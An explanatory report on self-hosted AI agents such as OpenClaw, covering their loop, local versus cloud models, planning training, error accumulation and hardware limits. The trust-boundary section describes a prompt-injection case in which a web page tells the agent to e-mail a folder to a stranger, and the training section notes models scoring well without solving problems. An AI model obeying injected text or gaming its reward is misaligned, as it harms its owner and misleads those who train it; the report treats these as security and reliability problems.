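# Self-hosted and edge AI agents: planning models on personal hardware and how to secure them

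## What is a self-hosted AI agent, and what is it made of?

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that runs on its owner's computer and uses a language model to carry out tasks there. It can read and write files, run commands, browse the web and send e-mail in the owner's name. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that people install at home or at work and instruct through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots. When a user asks for a bug to be fixed, a chatbot suggests a change for the user to inspect, whereas an agent changes the code itself, tests the change and saves it to the project from the user's account, rarely pausing for the user to check its work.

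Terminology in the field is still loose, but the programmer Simon Willison offers a useful definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a function that the surrounding program executes when the model outputs a call to it. An agent is self-hosted if the program that runs the loop, called the runtime or harness, is on hardware the owner controls. The model may also run on the owner's hardware, or it may run in a data centre and be accessed over the internet. Much of what people hope to gain from self-hosting depends on where the model runs.

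### One request, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows one request through the loop that OpenClaw and similar programs share. The request is to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

The message reaches the gateway, the component that connects the agent to chat apps and other outside services. The gateway checks whether the sender is allowed to talk to the agent, for instance by consulting a list of approved accounts. The loop can also start without a message from a person, through a timer, a notice from another web service, or a "heartbeat", a regular wake-up at which the agent checks whether anything needs doing.

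The runtime then assembles the model's input. A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, the weights, which its developers set by training it. It takes in text as tokens (a thousand of them make roughly 750 English words) and puts out further tokens. The weights do not change from one call to the next, so whatever the model needs to know about this user and this task has to be in the input every time. Pirch and colleagues write the main part of that input, the system prompt, as

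*p* = *f*(*I*, *M*, *T*, *S*, *C*)

where *I* is the agent's identity (its name, its manner, how it should address its owner), *M* the stored memories that bear on the event, *T* the available tools, *S* the descriptions of installed skills and *C* the history of the current session. In the weather case *M* supplies the user's location, and *T* includes a weather service and something that can write spreadsheets. The user's own message follows as a second prompt.

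The runtime starts a message list with these two prompts and passes it to the model. If the output is a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format, the runtime executes the call, appends the result to the list and sends the whole list back to the model. For example, the first round might fetch the forecast and the second might write seven rows to a file. The loop ends when the model's output signals that the task is complete, or when the number of rounds reaches a preset maximum. The runtime then sends a reply through the gateway. Depending on the settings, the user may see only that reply and not the intermediate results, some of which can contain private data.

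OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* describes nearly the same sequence and adds a last stage, persistence, in which the runtime saves the session.

The list grows with every round, and all of it must fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The list can also start out large. One user whose post Ma and colleagues collected complained that a message containing only the word "test" used more than 100,000 input tokens. When the window fills up, most runtimes compact the list by replacing its older part with a summary. Details get lost, and any mistake in the summary stays in the agent's working record.

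An agent's memory is the information it keeps between sessions. The agents that Pirch and colleagues examined store it in text files, some for long-term lessons and others for daily notes. Similar files describe the agent's identity, and the owner fills them in at installation by answering questions. These files usually also contain security advice, such as a warning not to follow instructions found on web pages. The model reads this advice as text, but the runtime does not enforce it, and later text in the model's input can override it.

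A skill is a package of instructions for some kind of task, whereas a tool is executable code with defined arguments, such as "write this file" or "run this command". The runtime generally doesn't execute a skill but adds its description to the model's input, and the model's output determines which tools run. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions with a different model or conversation. Some skills also include code, so installing one of these puts a third party's program on the owner's machine.

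### Where the model runs

Most commonly, the runtime is local and the model is remote. Files, passwords, memory and tools stay on the owner's machine, and commands run there. The machine doesn't need to be powerful, because the heavy computation happens elsewhere. TechRadar's *Best hardware options for deploying OpenClaw* recommends an $80 Raspberry Pi for tinkerers. But in every round the runtime sends the model's provider the message list, along with whatever the tools have read. The provider can filter or refuse requests, change the price or end the service. In March 2026 Anthropic restricted Pro and Max subscribers' use of its Claude models in open agent platforms. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw 🦀* (2026) offered those users a way to move their agents to other models. Hugging Face hosts such models, so it has an interest in the switch.

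A local runtime can also use a local model, which runs on the owner's own hardware. This requires an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. A small server program loads the weights, and the runtime sends the message list to an address on the same machine. No provider sees the data or can withdraw the model, but there is also no provider-side filtering, as OpenClaw's documentation page *Local models* warns. The agent's tools may still contact outside services. For example, an agent that looks up the weather sends a query to a weather service.

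The remaining option is to use a local model for part of the work and a remote one for the rest. These mixtures divide the work in several ways that matter for privacy, although people usually picture a local model that sends the hard steps to the cloud. OpenClaw's built-in fallback switches models when one returns an error, whether or not the step was hard. An owner who sets a local model first and a hosted one as the fallback will therefore send the conversation to a provider whenever the local server fails. Another setup keeps short prompts local and sends only oversized ones to a hosted model.

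*Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) divides the work between the cloud and the device according to whether it requires personal data. The cloud model writes a program for the task without seeing the personal data. The program runs on the device and uses a small language model (SLM) there to interpret data, for example to judge what an e-mail is about. Without the small model, such programs fail when a task depends on the meaning of the data. Adding it raised their success rate on AppWorld, a set of test tasks in simulated everyday apps, by 2.2 to 14.9 percentage points, but this closed only part of the gap to agents that send everything to the cloud.

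*AgBench* (Han, Saikumar et al., 2026) is the fullest comparison of the arrangements. It covers 60 tasks, from office documents to software repair, run on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. Tools always ran on that machine, and only the model's location changed. The researchers marked 527 sensitive items in the task materials, such as passwords and private e-mails, and counted how many appeared in the cloud model's inputs.

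| Arrangement | Tasks completed, of 60 | Sensitive items that reached the cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model only | 50 | 76% |
| Mixture, cloud model leads and delegates | 39 | 71% |
| Mixture, local model leads and consults | 44 | 22% |
| Local model only | 35 | 0% |

These results are from running one task at a time. Repeat runs differed by up to six tasks, so the order of the two mixtures could be chance, but the gap between 50 and 35 is unlikely to be. The remote model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which some OpenClaw users run on their own Macs, and a leading proprietary model would probably have widened the gap. Handing work to a local model barely reduced data exposure as long as the cloud model directed the task, because the cloud model still received the files and progress reports. Exposure fell only when the local model worked first and called on the cloud model later. The zero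 exposure figure covers only data that reached cloud models, because the team did not track what the tools themselves sent out.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw 2.0

AutoGPT introduced a wide public to the idea of running a language model in a loop with tools. Toran Bruce Richards released it on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user gave it a goal, and it broke the goal into sub-tasks and worked through them using web searches and files. It often repeated the same sub-task endlessly, and every step cost money, at three cents or more per thousand input tokens. Longer context windows and models with better tool use have since made much longer runs practical.

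Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on November 24, 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Anthropic complained that this sounded too much like Claude, and within a week the project was renamed Moltbot and then OpenClaw. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the software. Pirch and colleagues argue that OpenClaw differed from earlier agents because it could extend itself, by installing skills from a marketplace or modifying its own code, and because it had such deep access to its user's accounts.

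OpenClaw 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026. The project credits 933 contributors with the release, which included about half of all the code changes it had ever accepted. Installation now builds on what is already on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and local models. Several people can also share a session with one agent.

Pirch and colleagues sort OpenClaw and its variants by design. OpenClaw represents the full-featured type. IronClaw drops some features to allow tighter restrictions, and Nanobot's code is small enough to read. NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, runs an existing agent inside a controlled environment.

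It is unclear how many people use self-hosted agents. The usual measure is the number of stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. A star is a kind of bookmark, so it shows that someone was interested at some point, not that they run the program. According to Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?*, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars at the start of March 2026 and 388,000 at the end of August, against 239,000 for its later rival Hermes Agent. Techzine also found that interest had levelled off since March, as OpenAI and Anthropic built similar functions into their own products.

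*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats second-hand figures that OpenClaw had more than three million monthly users and more than 500,000 running copies in over 80 countries in April 2026. These figures imply about six users per copy, although the program is designed for one. The paper also gives about 500,000 as the number of copies visible from the open internet. OpenClaw's gateway by default accepts connections only from its own machine, so many more copies should have been running without being visible. The 500,000 figure is therefore better read as a rough minimum for the number of running copies.

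### Why people host their own

Privacy is the first reason given. TechRadar says OpenClaw keeps data within the owner's purview, but also that it relies on cloud services to run the model. Both can be true of stored files, but not of whatever the agent reads. In a household example that OpenClaw's developers use for version 2.0, the agent watches a parent's inbox for messages from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. If the model is remote, its provider receives the text of each e-mail the agent checks, whereas with a local model that text stays at home, apart from the alert sent through Telegram.

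Cost is another reason, and it may matter more to users. Ma and colleagues had a language model sort 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw by the value at stake in each. Autonomy led with 19.9%, just ahead of dependability, and affordability followed with 14.0%. Privacy was not among the five most frequent. One person can write many posts, and Reddit doesn't represent the public, so these percentages don't show how common each concern is among people in general. But the posts do contain specific complaints about cost, such as one from a user who discovered that the agent's heartbeats were calling a paid Claude model 48 times a day to check whether anything was on the schedule.

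Alex Lisle, chief technology officer of the security firm Reality Defender, moved work in-house for this reason. According to IT Brew's *The case for bringing AI compute in-house (and on a road trip)*, Lisle keeps four Nvidia DGX Spark workstations by the desk, each running a different open model. One model writes code for routine jobs such as fixing reports and another looks for flaws in it, sometimes for eight or nine rounds. This process used millions of tokens when it ran on cloud models. Now each extra round adds only the cost of electricity, and the company's data never leaves the building. The saving depends on doing all the work locally. Han and Saikumar found that combining local and cloud models, with the local model in the lead, cost more in cloud fees than using the cloud alone when the desktop ran one task at a time. The combination produced more output, and less of its input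 qualified for the discount that providers give on reused input.

A local model also keeps working when the internet connection fails. This is useful for sorting files or editing a document, but makes little difference to an agent that handles e-mail.

### The trust boundary

In all three arrangements, the commands run on the owner's machine, so it matters what they can access. A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that may act freely from the parts whose requests something else has to check. In OpenClaw, the gateway is on the trusted side, along with the owner's credentials and the rules about what the agent may do. Each gateway has one trust boundary, and OpenClaw advises owners to treat anyone who can change the gateway's configuration as a trusted operator.

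An agent's commands can run in a sandbox, an environment that lets a program reach only the files, network addresses and functions it has been granted. OpenClaw supports several kinds of sandbox. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, however, sandboxing is off by default, and commands run directly on the gateway's machine without asking the owner first. The developers justify these defaults on the grounds that OpenClaw is intended as a personal assistant for one person who trusts it.

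The weather request shows why trusting the owner is not enough. The forecast enters the same message list as the owner's instruction, and the model receives both as text. If the weather page also contained an instruction to e-mail the contents of a certain folder to a stranger, the model's next output might be the tool call that does it. Prompt injection is the placing of text in material the agent reads so that the model takes it for an instruction. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested mix trusted and untrusted text in the same message list. They conclude that a runtime should check its own model's requests, as an operating system checks those of a user who may have been deceived.

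Anyone deciding whether to run such an agent therefore needs to know how much of the work it can do, particularly with a model that fits on the owner's hardware, and what stops it from doing things it shouldn't.

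## How do models learn to plan over many steps, and where do long plans fail?

In every round of the agent's loop, the runtime depends on the model for a sensible next step. That ability comes from training.

A language model first trains by predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text. That text includes manuals, worked solutions and project plans, so after this stage the model can write a plausible plan, but it is much worse at noticing when a step has failed. Models answer hard questions better when the prompt asks for intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A reasoning model writes such steps without being asked, because further training has rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe for such a model a few months later, in *DeepSeek-R1*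 (2025).

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Models learn to plan through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek's researchers started with a model that had not been trained on human examples of step-by-step reasoning and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a simple program scored them by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. A second score, weighted equally, checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right markers.

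What counts in training is how an answer did relative to the other answers to the same problem. The group-relative advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

where *r*ᵢ is the reward of that answer, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the four correct answers more probable and the text of the other twelve less so. The full formula also caps how far one update can move the probabilities, and it penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

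If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Only problems the model solves some of the time are useful, so it is hard to start training a weak model on long tasks.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, which made more than five million answers, too many to score without automation. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and start over, although the reward covered only the result and the format. The researchers avoided using another neural network to score the reasoning because they had seen models find ways to score well without solving the problem.

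This first version's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument, so DeepSeek added several stages for the released model. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one of them was ordinary training on about 800,000 samples, which combined the best of the model's own answers with material unrelated to reasoning.

Training that depends on checkable answers has shaped what models are good at. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the result. Much of what people ask of a personal agent can't be verified this way, such as writing a tactful reply to a landlord.

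### From single answers to episodes with tools

For agents, developers apply the same idea to whole episodes. They start several copies of a task, each in its own fresh environment, and let the model work through tool calls until it finishes or runs out of rounds. A program then checks the outcome, such as whether the software's tests pass or the right entry is in the calendar. Developers compute the update only from tokens the model wrote, not from tool results.

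When the only reward comes at the end, longer episodes make the training signal less precise. If a run has 80 good steps and one fatal mistake, every step gets the same low score, and training makes the good steps less likely along with the bad one. This averages out over many episodes, but each long episode may take minutes or hours of computing.

The design of the training environments also affects how far to trust published scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues point out that developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it in environments that closely mimic the benchmark's tasks.

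Newer open-weight models have surpassed DeepSeek's 2025 results. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. In their tests on four agent benchmarks covering programming, web research and office work, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 less than five months after Opus 4.5 was released. However, these models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by scaling01.

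### Passing a large model's reasoning to a small one

Small models mostly learn to plan through distillation. A large model writes out solutions to many problems, a program discards the wrong ones, and the small model trains to reproduce the rest token by token. For agents, the training data is recorded episodes that include the reasoning before each tool call. Distillation corrects the small model at every token, while reinforcement learning gives it one score per attempt and relies on it to find a solution on its own first. DeepSeek released several small models trained this way and reported that they reasoned better than the original developers' instruction-tuned versions.

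During distillation, a small model always continues text that a better model wrote. In use, it continues its own text, including its mistakes, and it has seen few examples of how to recover from them. This mismatch, called exposure bias, matters for long tasks. Reinforcement learning after distillation can reduce it, because the small model then trains on its own attempts.

### What planning amounts to at run time

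*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) distinguishes planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, or carrying them out. In the paper's example, an agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts and then choose.

Most self-hosted agents plan in text, either in the reasoning before a tool call or in a to-do file that they write and reread, and have no separate planning component. For example, an agent booking a flight splits the task into parts and runs a first search. If the airline's site returns flights for the wrong week, that result enters the message list, and the agent can correct the date or try another site in its next output.

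An agent can also plan every step before it starts. The model writes the full plan, often as a program, and ordinary code executes it. The scheme described earlier uses this approach, with a cloud model writing a program for the user's device without seeing personal data. Code doesn't lose count during a long task, the owner can read the plan before it runs, and the whole job may need only one call to a large model. The approach fails when a later step depends on something nobody could know at the start. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the typical example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts.

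Revising the plan at every step helps the agent handle surprises, but it requires a model call per step and makes the message list longer. Each call is also another chance for the model to make a mistake or drift from the original request. A sensible compromise is to make a rough plan that leaves the details of later steps open, and to use a program for any part that repeats.

An agent can hand parts of the job to sub-agents. The runtime opens a new message list containing a short brief, a model works on it with its own tools, and only the result goes back to the main agent. This keeps the main list short and free of the sub-agent's false starts. It suits work that splits into independent parts, which debugging rarely does. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many workers could do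 them in parallel. The brief is the weak point, because a sub-agent looking for a hotel won't know that the traveller uses a wheelchair unless that is in the brief. Delegating to a weaker model can also make the results worse, as Han and Saikumar's cloud model completed fewer tasks when it passed work to a local model than when it worked alone.

### How errors add up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, and a single error ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a hundred steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to get the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s*:

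*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 139 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. An agent can achieve this by repairing more of its errors, even if it makes just as many. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps end in lasting damage, and it completes a hundred steps with a probability of about 0.90. If it repairs only half its errors, the probability is about 0.61. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in the tasks models can complete mainly to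 better reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

A repair rate of 90% is least plausible for a small model on a long task. Some errors can't be undone, such as an e-mail sent to the wrong person, and the agent has to find the others before it can repair them. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the individual steps of agents' runs. On the longest quarter of the runs, their accuracy at locating the first error fell more sharply than their accuracy at judging steps in general, and smaller open models generally declined more than leading ones.

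Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either. A forum post, *louismegatron's shortform*, argues that cheaper Chinese models can match leading Western ones by running twice, since *k* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is one half, two attempts would give a 75% chance of success. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If attempts on the mixed third succeed half the time, the first attempt succeeds on 50% of all tasks, a second raises that to 58%, and no number of attempts gets beyond 67%. Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise which attempt worked.

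### When one error leads to the next

The assumption fails in a more damaging way within a single run. Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The input contains both the plan and the knowledge, so any failure must be in execution.

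The team tested open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow a record full of errors with more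 errors. Larger models overcame only the effect of length. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell after a faulty one.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show this effect and kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right over continuing the text, or because the runtime drops the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. Deleting old turns from the input also helped the non-reasoning models, which supports using sub-agents with short message lists. Telling a model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem.

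Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, managed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model at the time, reached 2,176, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432.

In practice, an agent with a shell would add the numbers with one line of code. The test also leaves out the ambiguity of real tasks and gives no credit for correcting a mistake. But the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

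### How long a task can models complete?

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long each takes. Agents then attempt every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate a model's probability of success from the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that probability is 50%. A two-hour horizon thus refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually works several times faster.

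OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. The best figures for comparing open and closed models come from late 2025, when METR still used its first set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). A post in the forum discussion *How far behind are open models* gives 58 minutes for the open-weight Kimi K2 of the same period, or 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR's update log lists no further open-weight model up to May 2026, and Kimi K2's horizon is weak evidence about Kimi K3's.

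The gap may be wider than the factor of five suggests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Extending a model's horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger advance than extending it from 3 minutes to 30. The individual horizon estimates are also rough. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the growth rate barely changed.

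Since then, the best models have become too capable for the test to measure well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 tasks in the current set take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that require judgement. For instance, when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

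Figures from actual workplaces are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

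Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes too far in treating such workplace data as proof that the METR chart is badly misleading, because the two measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR warns that agents do worse on messier tasks. People often give personal agents vague requests that draw on years of unstated context, so the workplace figures are probably a better guide to how well an agent will handle such requests. But those figures come from difficult research work, and personal tasks such as sorting an inbox are easier.

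### How small models fail

Small models share these weaknesses and have less room for error. They typically fail by losing facts. In the running-total experiment, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 after an error-free history, so a small model can lose track of facts even without earlier mistakes. An agent that learned in round 3 that the meeting had moved to Thursday may book a room for Wednesday in round 40. Compaction makes this more likely if the summary omits the change. Writing key facts to a file and putting them back into the input before each important step helps and uses few tokens.

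Long plans also fail when an agent keeps repeating an attempt that didn't work. AutoGPT did this, probably because of self-conditioning. After five failed versions of a command, a similar sixth is a natural continuation of the text. Thinking mode should help, but it produces many more tokens, which takes time on a home computer. A runtime can also count near-identical calls and stop the agent, or restart it with a clean message list and a one-line note on what didn't work.

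Malformed tool calls are a more basic problem. If a call has a missing bracket or an invented argument name, the runtime cannot execute it and returns an error message, which adds another failure to the message list. The program that serves a local model can prevent this by blocking every token that would break the format, though a valid call may still name the wrong file. Sinha and colleagues found that format errors were not the main cause of failure even in their small models, but those models only had to output a number, which is far simpler than a call with several arguments.

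One contributor to the same forum discussion uses both Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B, a model small enough to run on a well-equipped personal computer. The contributor writes that Qwen automates a lot of boring programming work well but "forces tight supervision". A well-built runtime can do part of that supervision, such as by running the tests after every change and blocking further changes until they pass.

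## How capable an agent fits on personal hardware?

How much memory a computer has and how fast it can read that memory largely determine which local models it can run. If a model doesn't fit in memory, the computer has to fetch parts of it from somewhere much slower. If the model fits but the memory is slow, it generates text slowly. Speed matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may generate thousands of tokens before its owner sees a result.

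### Fitting the model into memory

A model's weights take up

*W* = *N* × *b* / 8 bytes

where *N* is the number of parameters and *b* the number of bits that store each one. Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs 54 GB, more than any gaming graphics card has.

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. In a block with a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as the whole number 2, which the computer later turns back into 0.2. At 4 bits, 27 billion parameters need 13.5 GB, but real files are larger because they also contain the scales and keep some layers at higher precision. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B takes up 55.6 GB in full and 16.8 GB in a common 4-bit version (Willison, *Qwen3.6-27B*,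 2026), or about 5 bits per parameter.

The rounding reduces accuracy somewhat. NVIDIA recommends 4-bit formats to developers to gain speed while keeping quality, and Epoch AI warns that more extreme quantisation tends to make output noticeably worse. Any loss affects every step an agent takes. If quantisation lowered the success rate per step from 99.5% to 99.3%, the chance of completing a hundred steps would fall from 61% to 50%.

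The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Its attention layers relate each token to the earlier ones, using two sets of numbers per token, the keys and the values. The server program stores these so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. This attention cache takes up

*C* = 2 × *L* × *h* × *d* × *q* × *n* bytes

where *L* is the number of attention layers, *h* the number of key-value heads in each layer, *d* the size of a head, *q* the bytes per number and *n* the number of tokens. According to Qwen's model card, Qwen3.6 27B has 64 layers, but only one in four uses full attention. The others keep a record of fixed size however long the text gets. With 16 full-attention layers, 4 key-value heads, a head size of 256 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 65,536 bytes. A list of 32,000 tokens needs 2.1 GB, and the full window of 262,144 tokens needs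 17 GB, as much as the quantised weights. With full attention in all 64 layers it would need 69 GB.

This is a tight fit on gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* tested the model's successor in September 2026. The reviewers could fit about 112,000 tokens on 24 GB cards, but only by quantising the cache as well. On the 32 GB RTX 5090, they could fit only 32,000 and 38,000 tokens with two server programs that are faster but need more memory. For running OpenClaw with a local model, NVIDIA specifies at least 32,000 tokens and recommends 64,000 or more. The OpenClaw user's one-word message, which came with more than 100,000 tokens of input, would have almost filled the window on a 24 GB card before the agent did anything.

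### How fast the model can write

To write one token, the computer has to read every weight that the token uses. This sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory delivers per second. For each token it generates, the computer reads the attention cache as well as model weights, so generation slows down as the cache grows.

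In a dense model, every token uses all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. According to Microsoft's *FW Qwen3.5 122B A10B*, the router in Qwen3.5 122B-A10B picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and a ninth is always in use. Each token uses about 10 billion of the model's 122 billion parameters. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. NVIDIA (2026) publishes a 4-bit version of this model. At that precision, the weights need about 61 GB of memory, but the computer reads only about 5 GB per token.

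The RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, suit these two designs differently. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory with a 512-bit connection, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists a speed of 28 gigabits per second per line, which gives a total bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. The DGX Spark has four times as much memory, 128 GB shared between processor and graphics chip, but NVIDIA gives its bandwidth as only 273 GB per second.

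| | Dense model, 27B | Mixture of experts, 122B with 10B active |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 61 GB |
| Weights read per token | 13.5 GB | about 5 GB |
| RTX 5090 | fits, at most 133 tokens/s | does not fit |
| DGX Spark | fits, at most 20 tokens/s | fits, at most 55 tokens/s |

A gaming PC can still run the larger model by keeping part of it in ordinary memory, which delivers roughly 80 GB per second. With a little over half of the weights in that memory, the PC would generate fewer than 30 tokens per second.

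Measured speeds are well below these limits. HotHardware's *Perplexity Portable Computer Turns NVIDIA DGX Spark Into An Out-Of-The-Box Local AI* reports 12 tokens per second on a DGX Spark for the dense Qwen3.8 27B, and 60 for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. On a single RTX 5090, Tom's Hardware got 20 tokens per second from the dense model with one server program and almost three times as many with another. A third program took about half an hour to start answering a very long input. The reviewers suspect a bug, because an older card didn't have the problem.

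Multi-token prediction can beat the limit. The model guesses several tokens ahead and checks them all in one pass over its weights, so each pass can produce more than one token. On a computer with two RTX 5090s, it raised the speed from 70–80 to 100–110 tokens per second. That computer would cost more than $13,000.

A mixture of experts is faster than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, but Epoch AI notes that it performs worse, though still better than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. In *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*, Artificial Analysis measured up to 170 tokens per second on hosted servers for a mixture with 3 billion active parameters and 48 for the dense model without reasoning. With reasoning, the dense model scored 52 on the firm's index of general ability and the mixture scored 30. The dense model is also about six months newer, so its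 design explains only part of the difference.

### Reading a long input

When a model reads its input, all the tokens are known in advance, so the computer can load a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. Memory bandwidth therefore hardly matters, and the amount of arithmetic limits reading speed. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, plus attention work that grows with the length of the text.

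A dense 27-billion-parameter model needs about 540 trillion operations to read 10,000 tokens. NVIDIA rates the DGX Spark at up to 1,000 trillion operations per second, but this figure assumes 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips certain zeros. At a tenth of that rate, reading would take between five and six seconds. The RTX 5090's rating is about 3.4 times as high, while its memory bandwidth is 6.6 times as high. The DGX Spark therefore lags the RTX 5090 less when reading a long document than when writing a long answer.

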